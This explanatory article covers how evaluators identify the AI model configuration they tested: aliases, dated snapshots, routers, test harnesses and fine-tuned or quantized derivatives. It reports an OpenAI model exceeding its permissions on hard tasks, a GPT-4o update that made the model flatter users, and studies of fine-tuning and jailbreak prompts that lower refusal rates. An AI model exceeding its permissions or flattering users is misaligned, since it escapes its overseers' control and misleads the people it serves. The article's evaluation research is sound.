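# How evaluators know which AI model they tested: names, versions, derivatives and proof of identity

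## What an evaluator has to identify

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system whose result other people intend to use. For example, a company measures how often its chatbot refuses to help build a weapon, or a government institute checks whether a model can break into a computer network. Regulators and customers then rely on the result for months, which they can do only if they can tell which system the testers examined. Cars and medicines are easy to identify because the maker puts a type or batch number on a product that then stays the same. Most people use a large AI model through an internet service, under a name such as GPT-5. The company that runs the service can change the model behind that name at any time, and other companies can sell the same model, or an altered copy, under the same name. The user sees only the text that the service returns.

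The core of such a service is a model, which consists of an architecture (the plan of the calculation) and weights (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, set during training). The weights are only part of the system, and the answer a user gets depends on a good deal more.

### From a request to an answer

Suppose a hospital's software asks a hosted model whether a patient can take two drugs together. The software sends the question, along with some settings, to an endpoint, which is a network address plus a model name. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the sampling settings control how the next one is chosen. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely ones more often. A seed fixes the random draws. Many recent models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which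 controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

The request first goes to a router, software that decides which machines will handle it and sometimes which model. A provider may try a change on a fraction of its users or apply different rules in different countries, so two people who request the same model name in the same minute can reach different systems.

Next the provider may add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. It might tell the model to recommend a pharmacist whenever a question concerns medicines. A safety classifier, usually a separate and smaller model, may check the question and block it, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. From outside, a refusal from a classifier can look the same as one from the model's weights. If the service has retrieval, it searches a database or the web and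 adds what it finds to the model's input, so the advice about the two drugs depends partly on what the database contained at the time. If the service has tools, the model can also run code or call other programs.

The serving software cuts all this text into tokens, loads the weights (perhaps rounded to save memory) and runs the calculation on particular chips. The chips matter a little because computers round after each step of arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and different chips and programs add in different orders. If two candidate words are almost tied, the difference can decide which one is chosen, and every later word depends on that choice.

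Together, these parts make up the served system. The list follows *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026), which calls one particular arrangement of the parts a configuration. The paper does not measure how much each part contributes, and no single figure could, because the contribution depends on what the evaluator is measuring. For example, a change of chips will probably not affect a refusal rate averaged over thousands of prompts, but a new classifier might change it a great deal.

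OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task exceeds its permissions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards". Ordinary customers got Sol with these protective layers on, so the figure may be correct but not apply to the model they used.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that providers make after release into layers. The model layer covers further training or compression of the weights. The system layer covers prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools and routing, and the surface layer covers differences such as those between a company's chatbot and the interface it sells to programmers. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance frameworks concentrate on the model layer, although many of the changes happen in other layers.

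### Kinds of name

Names for AI models vary widely in how much they cover. A family name such as "GPT-5" refers to a product line with several models, so "GPT-5 refuses such requests" is ambiguous until someone specifies which GPT-5 model they mean.

An alias is a name that a program can call and that the provider can point to a newer version. In the spring of 2026, the alias gpt-4o pointed to a version from August 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found in the changelog of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that the company has kept the name deepseek-chat in service since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the model. Aliases let a customer's software keep working and improve without anyone changing it, but they make it harder for a tester to know which version was tested. Some names are also ambiguous, such as "gpt-5", which is a family name in a newspaper and an alias in a line of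 code.

A snapshot is a version that the provider promises not to change. It has its own identifier, which often includes a date. For example, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is the snapshot behind the alias just mentioned. This is usually the most exact name that a customer of a closed service can ask for, but the provider's promise may cover less than the customer supposes. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a dated name fixes the identifier but not the configuration behind it. When they tracked OpenAI's system_fingerprint field, a code meant to mark that configuration, it kept changing under dated names.

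Testers sometimes also confuse settings with versions, calling an experiment reproducible because they set the temperature to 0 and fixed the seed. Abraham and Bucknall explain that these settings reduce random variation while the same snapshot is running, but don't keep that snapshot running.

A checkpoint is the weights as saved at one point in training. Developers release only a few of the many checkpoints they save. The difference between a checkpoint and a snapshot matters most when an auditor gets access before launch, because the public may receive a later checkpoint than the one the auditor tested, under the same name. A derivative is a model that someone has made from another by training it further, merging it with a third model, compressing it or changing it in a similar way. Its weights are different, or at least stored differently, and its maker may or may not rename it.

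### Two assertions in one safety claim

Ristea and Mavroudis split a claim such as "model M refuses 98% of requests for help with malware" into two assertions. The substantive assertion is that testers examined some configuration and found that it refused 98% of the time. The referential assertion is that people who use the name M today, in the circumstances the claim is meant for, reach that configuration. Either can fail while the other holds. A sloppy test can make the substantive assertion false even when the system is perfectly identified. If the provider has replaced the system since a careful test, the result is still true of the old system, but people who use the name M no longer reach it.

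The two failures look alike from outside. If a second group repeats the malware test and gets 80%, the first group may have made a mistake, the second may have worded its prompts differently, or the provider may have changed the system in between. Without a fixed system, the second group cannot rule out the last explanation, so it cannot tell whether it has contradicted the first result. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days. The label stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a week earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

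This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Earlier research mostly dealt with sellers who secretly swap one model for another, but Ristea and Mavroudis start from ordinary maintenance. A provider that fixes a safety problem by changing a filter improves the service, but every earlier test was then run on a different version of it.

They put the referential half into symbols. Let I be the set of identifiers and S the set of configurations that matter for a given class of claims. A resolution is a mapping

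r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

which takes each identifier either to a configuration or to nothing, written ⊥. What a name leads to can depend on who calls it and when, so r(i; c) stands for what identifier i leads to at observation c. A context C is a set of such observations; it might be a period of time, a country, a group of users or a mixture of these. The resolution is stable for i over C if every observation in C reaches the same thing:

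stable(r, i, C) holds if there is one s such that r(i; c) = s for every c in C.

A claim about the identifier i, meant for use in C, is bound if stable(r, i, C) holds and i does not lead to ⊥. Otherwise it is unbound.

Suppose a laboratory tests an alias in March and offers the result to anyone in Europe until the end of the year, so C contains every European call from March to December. In June the provider moves the alias to a new snapshot. r(i; March) and r(i; June) then differ, so the claim is unbound. It would be unbound even if the new snapshot scored the same, because a reader could not tell that from the name. The laboratory could bind the claim by limiting C to March, but the claim would then be of no use to a reader in July.

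Or it could name the snapshot, and the provider could withdraw that snapshot in September. Every call after that would return an error. The name's resolution would be stable over the autumn, but only because it would never lead to a model. The definition of a bound claim needs its second condition to exclude this case.

Ristea and Mavroudis count a resolution as unstable when a name leads to "more than one materially different configuration", but the definitions leave it to judgement which differences are material. If replacing a single server counted, almost no claim about a hosted model would ever be bound, whereas if only new weights counted, a provider could remove every safety classifier and the system would still be considered the same. It seems sensible to let the answer depend on the claim (S contains only the configurations relevant to some class of claims), but then a tester has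 to know in advance which parts affect the property under test, and often does not.

### How software engineers refer to things

Other parts of computing have solved this problem to different degrees. Programmers keep the history of their code in Git, a system that stores each saved state as a commit. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a short string computed from the commit's content, so changing any bit of the content changes the identifier. A branch, such as "main", is a label that Git moves to each new commit added to it, so the same name refers to different code over time. A tag marks a release, and programmers by convention leave it in place, although Git allows them to move or delete it.

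A CVE entry identifies a finding. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a public record of one security flaw and lists the affected software and versions. An administrator can compare that list with what is installed to see whether the warning applies. Readers want something very similar from an AI safety evaluation. The CVE system works because the version numbers in the record refer to software that does not change after publication.

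A DOI, the identifier that journals attach to articles, relies on a central registry that records where each article is. Publishers update the entry when they move the article. Contracts and habit keep DOIs reliable, but nothing technical stops a DOI from leading to the wrong document.

An alias behaves like a branch. A snapshot resembles a tag or a DOI, because evaluators have to trust the provider not to change what it refers to. Hosted AI systems have no common equivalent of the commit. Anyone who holds a file of weights can compute its hash, but the hash covers only that file, not the prompt, the classifiers, the router or anything else on the request's path. Without an equivalent of the commit, AI also lacks a working equivalent of the CVE entry, because an evaluator can document a finding carefully and still have no exact version to put in the record.

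### When the test setup is part of the system

The changeable parts described so far belong to the provider, but the evaluator adds some too. Testing a model on a long task requires a harness, the software around the model that passes it each new situation, carries out its choices and manages what it remembers. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small game-like environments, show how much the harness can matter. The environments come without instructions, so the model has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it.

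OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a "provider adapter" and 70.3% on the standard harness, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The adapter lets the model carry its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that harness with 81.2%, but Astra would rank above it if Astra's score with the adapter were used instead.

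More detail is available for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning state between requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and condenses long conversations. The scores were these:

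| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

ARC Prize's summary gives only the best figure from each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, and those two runs differ in reasoning effort as well as in harness. At equal effort, the gap between harnesses is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Going from medium to maximum effort adds 24 points in the standard harness but almost nothing in the adapter. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. An evaluator therefore cannot measure the effect of each part once and add the effects up, and a score applies only to the combination that was tested.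 For the same reason, Constantin's title overstates the harness's role a little. The harness did not solve the games by itself, and the same weights still solved more than half of the benchmark in the standard harness.

The incomplete description soon led to a misleading comparison. The opening of OpenAI's launch post gives the 99.9% without naming the harness. News outlets then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Constantin notes that The Next Web, where the article appeared, had printed the same comparison. Both numbers were accurate, but they came from different tests. The same mistake could be more serious in a safety evaluation. A tester checking whether a model was capable enough to be dangerous, with only the standard harness, would have reported a much weaker system than the same weights with the adapter.

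A full description of GPT-6.2 Astra's result would thus give the model, the harness and the reasoning effort, but the model's name alone may not identify the version tested. Customers liked the model less than early reviewers had. An OpenAI employee attributed part of the difference to changes the company made in the last days before launch, after some reviewers had already used the model, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. Those reviewers and the customers had used different versions under the same name.

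## Model names, aliases and dated versions

Each provider has its own rules about which of its model names can be switched to a newer version, and both OpenAI and Anthropic changed their rules in 2026.

### Names with and without dates

OpenAI used to put a date in the name of each snapshot, and it still did so for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model's page in OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-5.5*, lists gpt-5.5 as the model's ID and gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 as its "default snapshot". A program that requests gpt-5.5 gets the April version until OpenAI changes the default, while one that requests the dated name should get that version until OpenAI retires it.

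The pattern changed in July with GPT-5.6. The equivalent page, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, lists a single snapshot, gpt-5.6-sol, which is also the model's ID. The shorter name gpt-5.6 is an alias for it. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra in the same way, with no dated name. Both pages still say that snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model", so the undated names are presumably fixed as well. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol under a new name instead of pointing gpt-6-sol to it, which fits this reading. But a reader who sees gpt-5.5 in one paper and gpt-5.6-sol in another can't tell from the names that only the first is an alias.

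Anthropic made a similar change with its Claude 4.6 generation and explained it more fully. Older Claude snapshots end in a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that model. Anthropic typically moved such aliases within a week of a new snapshot's release, and advised customers to use the dated names for anything important. Names since Claude 4.6 have no date. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself the snapshot, and any updated version gets a new ID. The two names look alike, but Anthropic may point claude-sonnet-4-5 to a different snapshot and has promised not to do so with claude-sonnet-4-6. Anthropic's even older aliases were easier to recognize because they ended in "-latest", as in claude-3-7-sonnet-latest.

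Anthropic calls it a "common misconception" that its new undated names move to newer versions. Abraham and Bucknall make this mistake in one passage of their paper, where they give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, though they describe the new rule correctly in another. In their scorecard, only two of nine providers publish a central list of what their aliases lead to. In its *Models overview*, Anthropic asks programmers to read a model's family name from a separate field called "line" instead of guessing it from the ID. The field is "opus" for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

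Anthropic undertakes not to update "the weights or configuration" of an existing Claude model ID, but explains on the same page that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change. It tells customers who notice a difference under an unchanged name that an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause. Anthropic therefore uses "configuration" much more narrowly than Ristea and Mavroudis do. A new classifier could make a refusal rate measured under claude-sonnet-4-6 out of date without Anthropic breaking its promise.

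OpenAI has published several examples of such changes. According to its *Changelog*, on 25 September 2026 it fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, three days after releasing them. It kept the names and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. In March, it had fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, also without changing the name, and told customers they did not need to do anything. In February, it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing the weights.

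Most safety testers could ignore the speed-up. The image fixes are harder to judge, because OpenAI gave opposite advice about two similar repairs and did not say how much either one had changed the answers. Testers should record the date of a test along with the model's name, so that readers can at least look up what the provider announced afterwards.

### "Stable", "preview", "latest" and "experimental"

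Google sorts the names of its Gemini models into four groups. A stable name points to one specific model, and such models "usually don't change". A preview name points to a version that customers may use in their products, but that Google can retire with at least two weeks' notice. A "latest" name is an alias that Google points to each new release of that kind of model, after two weeks' notice by email. Google doesn't promise that experimental names will be stable, and under an older version of its rules it could replace an experimental model with another without notice.

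"Stable", "preview" and "experimental" describe how finished a model is, while "latest" marks an alias that Google can point to any of these three kinds of release. In January 2026 Google moved gemini-flash-latest to gemini-3-flash-preview, and in May it moved the alias to gemini-3.5-flash, a finished release. For the four months in between, users of the alias were running a preview model and could not tell from the name. Google has a different rule on its cloud platform, where it promises that an auto-updated alias always leads to the latest stable model.

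OpenAI's closest equivalent is chat-latest. OpenAI calls it a "snapshot", a term for a fixed version, but also says it "points to" the latest model in ChatGPT. The changelog has five entries for it between May and October 2026. In May and June, the alias led to the latest "Instant" model, the quick one in ChatGPT. In August it led to the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers, and by October the description also covered business customers. So OpenAI changed both the model behind the alias and the rule for choosing it. An alias with a version number in its name can also change models. OpenAI moved gpt-5.3-chat-latest to a newer model 13 days after introducing it.

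A model's name can also keep working after the model is shut down. In March 2026 Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, eleven days after announcing the date in its changelog, and pointed the name gemini-3-pro-preview to its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In October it did the same with two non-preview models. Requests for gemini-3.7-flash, which was eight weeks old at the time, now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for gemini-3.5-flash, which Google had earlier used as its example of a stable name, now go to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

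For an evaluator, this kind of redirect is worse than a shutdown. If the old name returns an error, a researcher repeating a test knows at once that the model is gone. With a redirect, the request succeeds, so someone who repeats a September test of gemini-3.5-flash in November gets answers from a different model and may conclude that the original result was wrong. The redirect is convenient, though, for a business whose software would otherwise stop working.

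The names discussed so far lead to the following:

| Name | What it leads to |
|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | The default snapshot, gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 |
| gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 | One fixed version |
| gpt-5.6 | An alias for gpt-5.6-sol |
| gpt-5.6-sol | The only listed snapshot of the model |
| chat-latest | The latest model in ChatGPT, under a changing definition |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | The most recent dated snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
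| claude-sonnet-4-6 | One fixed version |
| gemini-flash-latest | The newest Flash release, finished or not |
| gemini-3.5-flash | One stable model until October 2026, then Gemini 3.6 Flash |

### Ten releases under the name deepseek-chat

The best-documented case of a model name being reassigned to new versions is deepseek-chat. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases under that name in the nineteen months from May 2024, ranging from DeepSeek's V2 generation to V3.2. When DeepSeek released V2.5, it kept both deepseek-chat and another name, deepseek-coder, so that existing software would keep working. It upgraded both to the new model, so anyone who then compared the two names was testing the same model twice.

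In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner to its new V4-Flash model and announced that both names would stop working on 24 July.

DeepSeek's changelog records these releases, so a reader who knows when a test took place can usually work out which version was tested. But if a paper reports a jailbreak rate for "deepseek-chat" without the test date, the rate could be for any of the ten releases. An experiment that ran across a release day may also have mixed results from two versions.

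The replacement names include a version number, but the model behind a name can still change. The V4-Flash that customers got in April was a preview. DeepSeek later upgraded the V4-Flash interface to DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, a model of the same structure and size that had gone through post-training again. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers shape how a model responds to people, including what it refuses. A change at this stage matters more than most to a safety tester, who could not detect it from the version number "V4". When the final V4-Pro followed, DeepSeek (2026) told customers that "Model names remain unchanged". By November, DeepSeek's *Change Log* was using the name deepseek-flash, without a version number.

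### GPT-4o in April 2025

Customers could look up each change to deepseek-chat. Users of GPT-4o had less information when an April 2025 update to ChatGPT made the model flatter them. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI explained that the update gave too much weight to signals of users' short-term approval, such as the thumbs-up button.

According to OpenAI's account of the episode, published in early May 2025, the company released the new model on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery but kept the new weights. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Within four days, a user of "GPT-4o" could have reached the old weights, the new weights or the new weights with a corrective prompt, and during the rollback two users could have reached different versions at the same moment. OpenAI also disclosed that it had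 made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same label.

Programmers who used a dated snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 were using a different version from the one in ChatGPT. This protected their software, but a safety test of the snapshot that weekend would have revealed nothing about the model ChatGPT's users were complaining about.

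With a visible version number, users could have said afterwards which version they were describing, and researchers could have separated conversations from that weekend from those of the week before. Better names would not have prevented the episode, though. OpenAI's pre-release test results looked good, although some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch specifically measured flattery.

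### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Sometimes the exact name is available, but people cause problems by shortening it. LMArena is a website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. The site uses these votes to rate each model. It hides the models' names until after the vote, though a model's style can sometimes reveal its identity.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put the model second on LMArena's leaderboard. The entry with that rating was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, and a note on one chart described it as optimised for conversation. But Meta offered the weights of a different version for download. Researchers who tried the downloadable model soon noticed that the LMArena version wrote longer, chattier answers with many more emojis.

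LMArena responded within days, saying that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected and should have made clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to human voters. It published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests, changed its rules and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also did well on LMArena. TechCrunch reported on 11 April that the released version ranked 32nd, below models that were many months old.

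The fall from 2nd to 32nd probably exaggerates the difference, since many models on the leaderboard have similar ratings and a modest drop in rating can move a model down many places. The rating also measures what voters like, which is weak evidence about safety. Still, the 2nd-place score did not apply to the model that developers could download.

The identifier on the leaderboard was quite precise by the earlier definitions, and as far as anyone knows it referred to a single model. But the public could not obtain that model, and people associated the advertised score with the family name, "Llama 4 Maverick". A safety score could mislead in the same way if a developer tested a cautious variant and published the result under the name of the whole family.

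### What OpenAI's system_fingerprint field reveals

All the names so far leave out the system around the model. OpenAI returns a code with each answer, in the system_fingerprint field, that comes closer to covering it. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether an evaluator could use this code as a fixed reference.

Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 values, 11,600 for each of six model names. For each measurement, they sent the same prompt to one name 100 times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. They made 116 measurements per name, or about two a day, using the same American account, internet address and access key throughout. Since only the time varied on the customer's side, they attribute changes in the code to OpenAI.

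| Model name | Kind of name | Share of the commonest value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 7.2% | 223 |

A perfectly steady service would have one value with a share of 100%. Dated names were slightly steadier than aliases, but even the steadiest had 37 values.

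These shares make exact replication very unlikely if a repeated answer must carry the same code as the original. If the codes have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that two answers drawn at random from the two months match is p₁² + p₂² + …, which cannot be larger than the biggest share. At most about one pair in ten would therefore match for gpt-4o, and at most about one in fourteen for gpt-4.1.

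The codes do, however, carry some information. The alias gpt-4o and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 values, which is 94.0% of the snapshot's values and 88.3% of the alias's. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to that snapshot at the time. gpt-4.1 and its dated version shared 156 values, or 95.7% of the snapshot's and 70.0% of the alias's. The other 67 values under the gpt-4.1 alias may have appeared because OpenAI sent some requests to other machines, or they may be rare values that the tests of the snapshot missed. The other two gpt-4o snapshots, from May and November 2024, shared no values with any other name.

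Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field cannot serve as a stable reference, and their counts support this. The study does not show that the models' behaviour kept changing, because it did not report whether answers with different codes differed. OpenAI has not published exactly what the field covers, so a new value might mean new weights, or only a new version of the serving software or another group of machines. The overlaps slightly favour a change in software or machines. The code seems to distinguish snapshots, so many of the values within one snapshot may well reflect variations in how OpenAI runs the same weights. Ristea and Mavroudis later likewise treat this variation as noise that a behavioural test should tolerate.

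The totals also do not distinguish a provider that keeps dozens of configurations running side by side from one that replaces its configuration every day, because both produce many values. When configurations run side by side, a large enough test samples the whole mixture, and a later test may sample much the same one, but when they are replaced daily, a later test cannot sample the earlier ones. Ristea and Mavroudis report that both happen, but the table does not show how much of each there was.

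A follow-up study could settle the question of behaviour fairly directly by sending a large and varied set of prompts, grouping the answers by code, and checking whether answers with different codes differ more than answers with the same code. The study would have to be done soon, because OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses interface. OpenAI also no longer lets customers set the temperature for GPT-6 Astra, and requires the Responses interface for calls that use tools. Google deprecated its temperature setting in July 2026. Evaluators of the newest models therefore have less information about the configuration than they had for GPT-4o, and less control over random variation.

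### Routers and fallbacks

Some names refer to several models by design. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it described the product as a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones and a router that chose between them. Its choice depended on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools and instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data from real use, including how often people switched models by hand. Once users reached their usage limit, smaller versions of the two models answered instead. At least four models could therefore answer as "GPT-5", depending on the wording of the question and how many the user had already asked. Programmers who requested gpt-5 from code skipped the router and got the reasoning model.

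The router can affect what users see as much as the models do. The day after the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the switching had been broken for part of the previous day and had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent; the models had not changed.

A test through a router measures a mixture. If the router sends a share p of the test prompts to the reasoning model, the overall refusal rate is

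R = p × R(reasoning) + (1 − p) × R(fast).

Suppose the reasoning model refuses 98% of harmful requests and the fast model 90%. If the router sends a quarter of the prompts to the reasoning model (p = 1/4), the system refuses 92%. If the provider raises that share to half, the system refuses 94%, although neither model has changed. The value of p has to come from the test prompts, because the router chooses by content and may send a very different share of ordinary conversation to the reasoning model. If a company reports only the two models' separate rates, readers can't work out the rate that users experience.

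A fallback is a second model that takes over when the first cannot or should not handle a request. GPT-5's smaller versions took over for people who had used up their allowance, and Claude Fable 5 has reportedly switched to Claude Opus 4.8 for some requests. If a provider uses a fallback when a service is busy, a test at a quiet hour will miss it. If the provider uses one for requests that look dangerous, the second model will answer the kind of prompts used in a safety test, and the result will be little evidence about the model named in its title. Testers therefore need to know which model produced each answer.

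### The case for and against aliases

The main argument for moving names is that improvements reach people who would never install them, such as companies that write a model's name into their software once and then leave it alone. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this arrangement. Everyone on the shared label got the flattering model, but OpenAI could also withdraw it from everyone in about a day. If users had been able to stay on that version, some would have kept it.

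A regulator who wants to know what ordinary customers are getting this week should probably test the alias those customers use, even though the result will stop applying once the alias points to a new version.

However, an alias can move a customer from a version they have tested carefully to a new one that is better on average but fails at the one task they depend on. Google recommends a specific stable model for most finished products, and OpenAI suggests chat-latest only for trying out recent improvements. The case for using a specific version is even stronger for published safety results, because later readers cannot request the version the alias pointed to on the day of the test unless someone recorded it.

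Customers on a fixed version still get many fixes, because providers can repair classifiers, prompts and image encoders without changing which version a name refers to, as the examples from Anthropic and OpenAI show. These customers mainly miss changes to the weights, so the argument that fixed versions miss out on fixes is also weaker than it first appears.

Evaluators who call an alias can still record which snapshot answered. OpenAI's interface, for example, returns a "model" field with each answer, and for an alias such as gpt-4o the field contains the dated name. Evaluators can log this field to see when the alias moved to a different snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall caution that the provider fills in the field and outsiders have no public way to check it. The field is also less useful for newer names such as gpt-5.6-sol. That is the model's only listed snapshot, so OpenAI has no more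 exact name to return than the one the customer sent.

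## Fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions of a model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, change its weights and publish the result under a name they choose. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, hosts over 2 million models, according to Cisco, and a popular one can have hundreds of derivatives. Tests of the original don't cover these derivatives, but the results may still be a good guide to some of them, depending on how their makers changed the weights.

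### How people make derivatives

Full fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples and can change every weight. The derivative has the same architecture and size as the original, and most of its weights usually stay close to their old values.

An adapter is a small set of new weights trained for use with a model's original weights, which stay unchanged. In the most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a layer with a weight matrix W uses W + BA instead, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter needs only about 131,000 numbers for that layer. The maker can publish the adapter as a separate file, or add BA to W and publish the sum, which then looks like any other fine-tuned model. A separate adapter does nothing without the original model, so an evaluator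 has to record both.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them:

W = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂, with λ between 0 and 1.

Merging models by averaging their weights needs no training, but the architectures have to match, and it works best when the models descend from the same original. An evaluator can't estimate the merged model's refusal rate by averaging its parents' rates, because a model's answers do not change in proportion to its weights.

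Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. In a typical 4-bit copy, every weight takes one of sixteen values, and each group of, say, 64 weights shares a scale that sets how far apart those values are. The copy is about a quarter of the original's size, and nearly every weight differs slightly from the original's.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the original method, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Many developers now train the student on text generated by the teacher instead. The student receives none of the teacher's weights. If the student started as an existing model, it is also a fine-tuned version of that model.

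### Harmful answers after fine-tuning

A model learns to refuse harmful requests mainly in post-training, and further training can make it refuse less often even when the new data is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used 14,624 examples from each dataset, in versions without safety-related questions. They repeated every run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used a separate model to judge how many requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled.

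Both models fulfilled substantially more of the harmful requests after training on either collection. The size of the increase varied with the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. When the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, the increase was much smaller. So most of the increase seems to come from the new content rather than from the process of fine-tuning.

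Fraser and colleagues describe both original models as instruction-tuned, but their footnotes link to the plain versions. The developers publish the instruction-tuned versions under separate names that include "Instruct". If the links are right, the original models had little safety training to lose, and some of the increase could come from the models learning to answer questions at all.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had already published. On several sets of harmful prompts, eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points worse than that model. One of the eight, the plain Llama-3.2-1B, is the Instruct model's parent rather than its derivative, and it scored 17.5 points worse. The other seven scored 3.1 points worse on average, ranging from 14.2 points worse to 6.2 points better. Four derivatives of another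 small model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no average fall in safety. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so these averages are not estimates for Hugging Face as a whole.

Some fine-tuning does no measurable harm. In one experiment in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), training on ordinary Alpaca examples left a model's harm score almost unchanged, moving it from 1.01 to 1.00. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that the apparent effect of fine-tuning can change with the choice of safety benchmark or judge. A reader therefore can't estimate a derivative's refusal rate by subtracting a standard amount from the original's, and someone has to test the derivative.

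People who have the weights can also remove refusals on purpose, often cheaply. A high refusal rate for an open-weight model is therefore evidence only about the unmodified files. Evidence that the original has a dangerous ability is more likely to apply to derivatives, which may well keep the ability after losing the refusals.

### Refusals after quantization

Quantization adds no new training data, so one might expect it to preserve safety results better. It often does, but not reliably. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies in two settings. In the "forced start", Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued it. In the "free start", the models received 400 jailbreak prompts (requests phrased to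 get around refusals) and began their own replies. The table gives the change in the share of requests that each model fulfilled, in percentage points:

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the changes of +6.2 and −10.3 percentage points are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and they go in opposite directions. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often (24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%), while the 4-bit Llama fulfilled fewer of the jailbreak prompts (34.8%, down from 45.0%). Llama also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so it did not get better at recognising harm.

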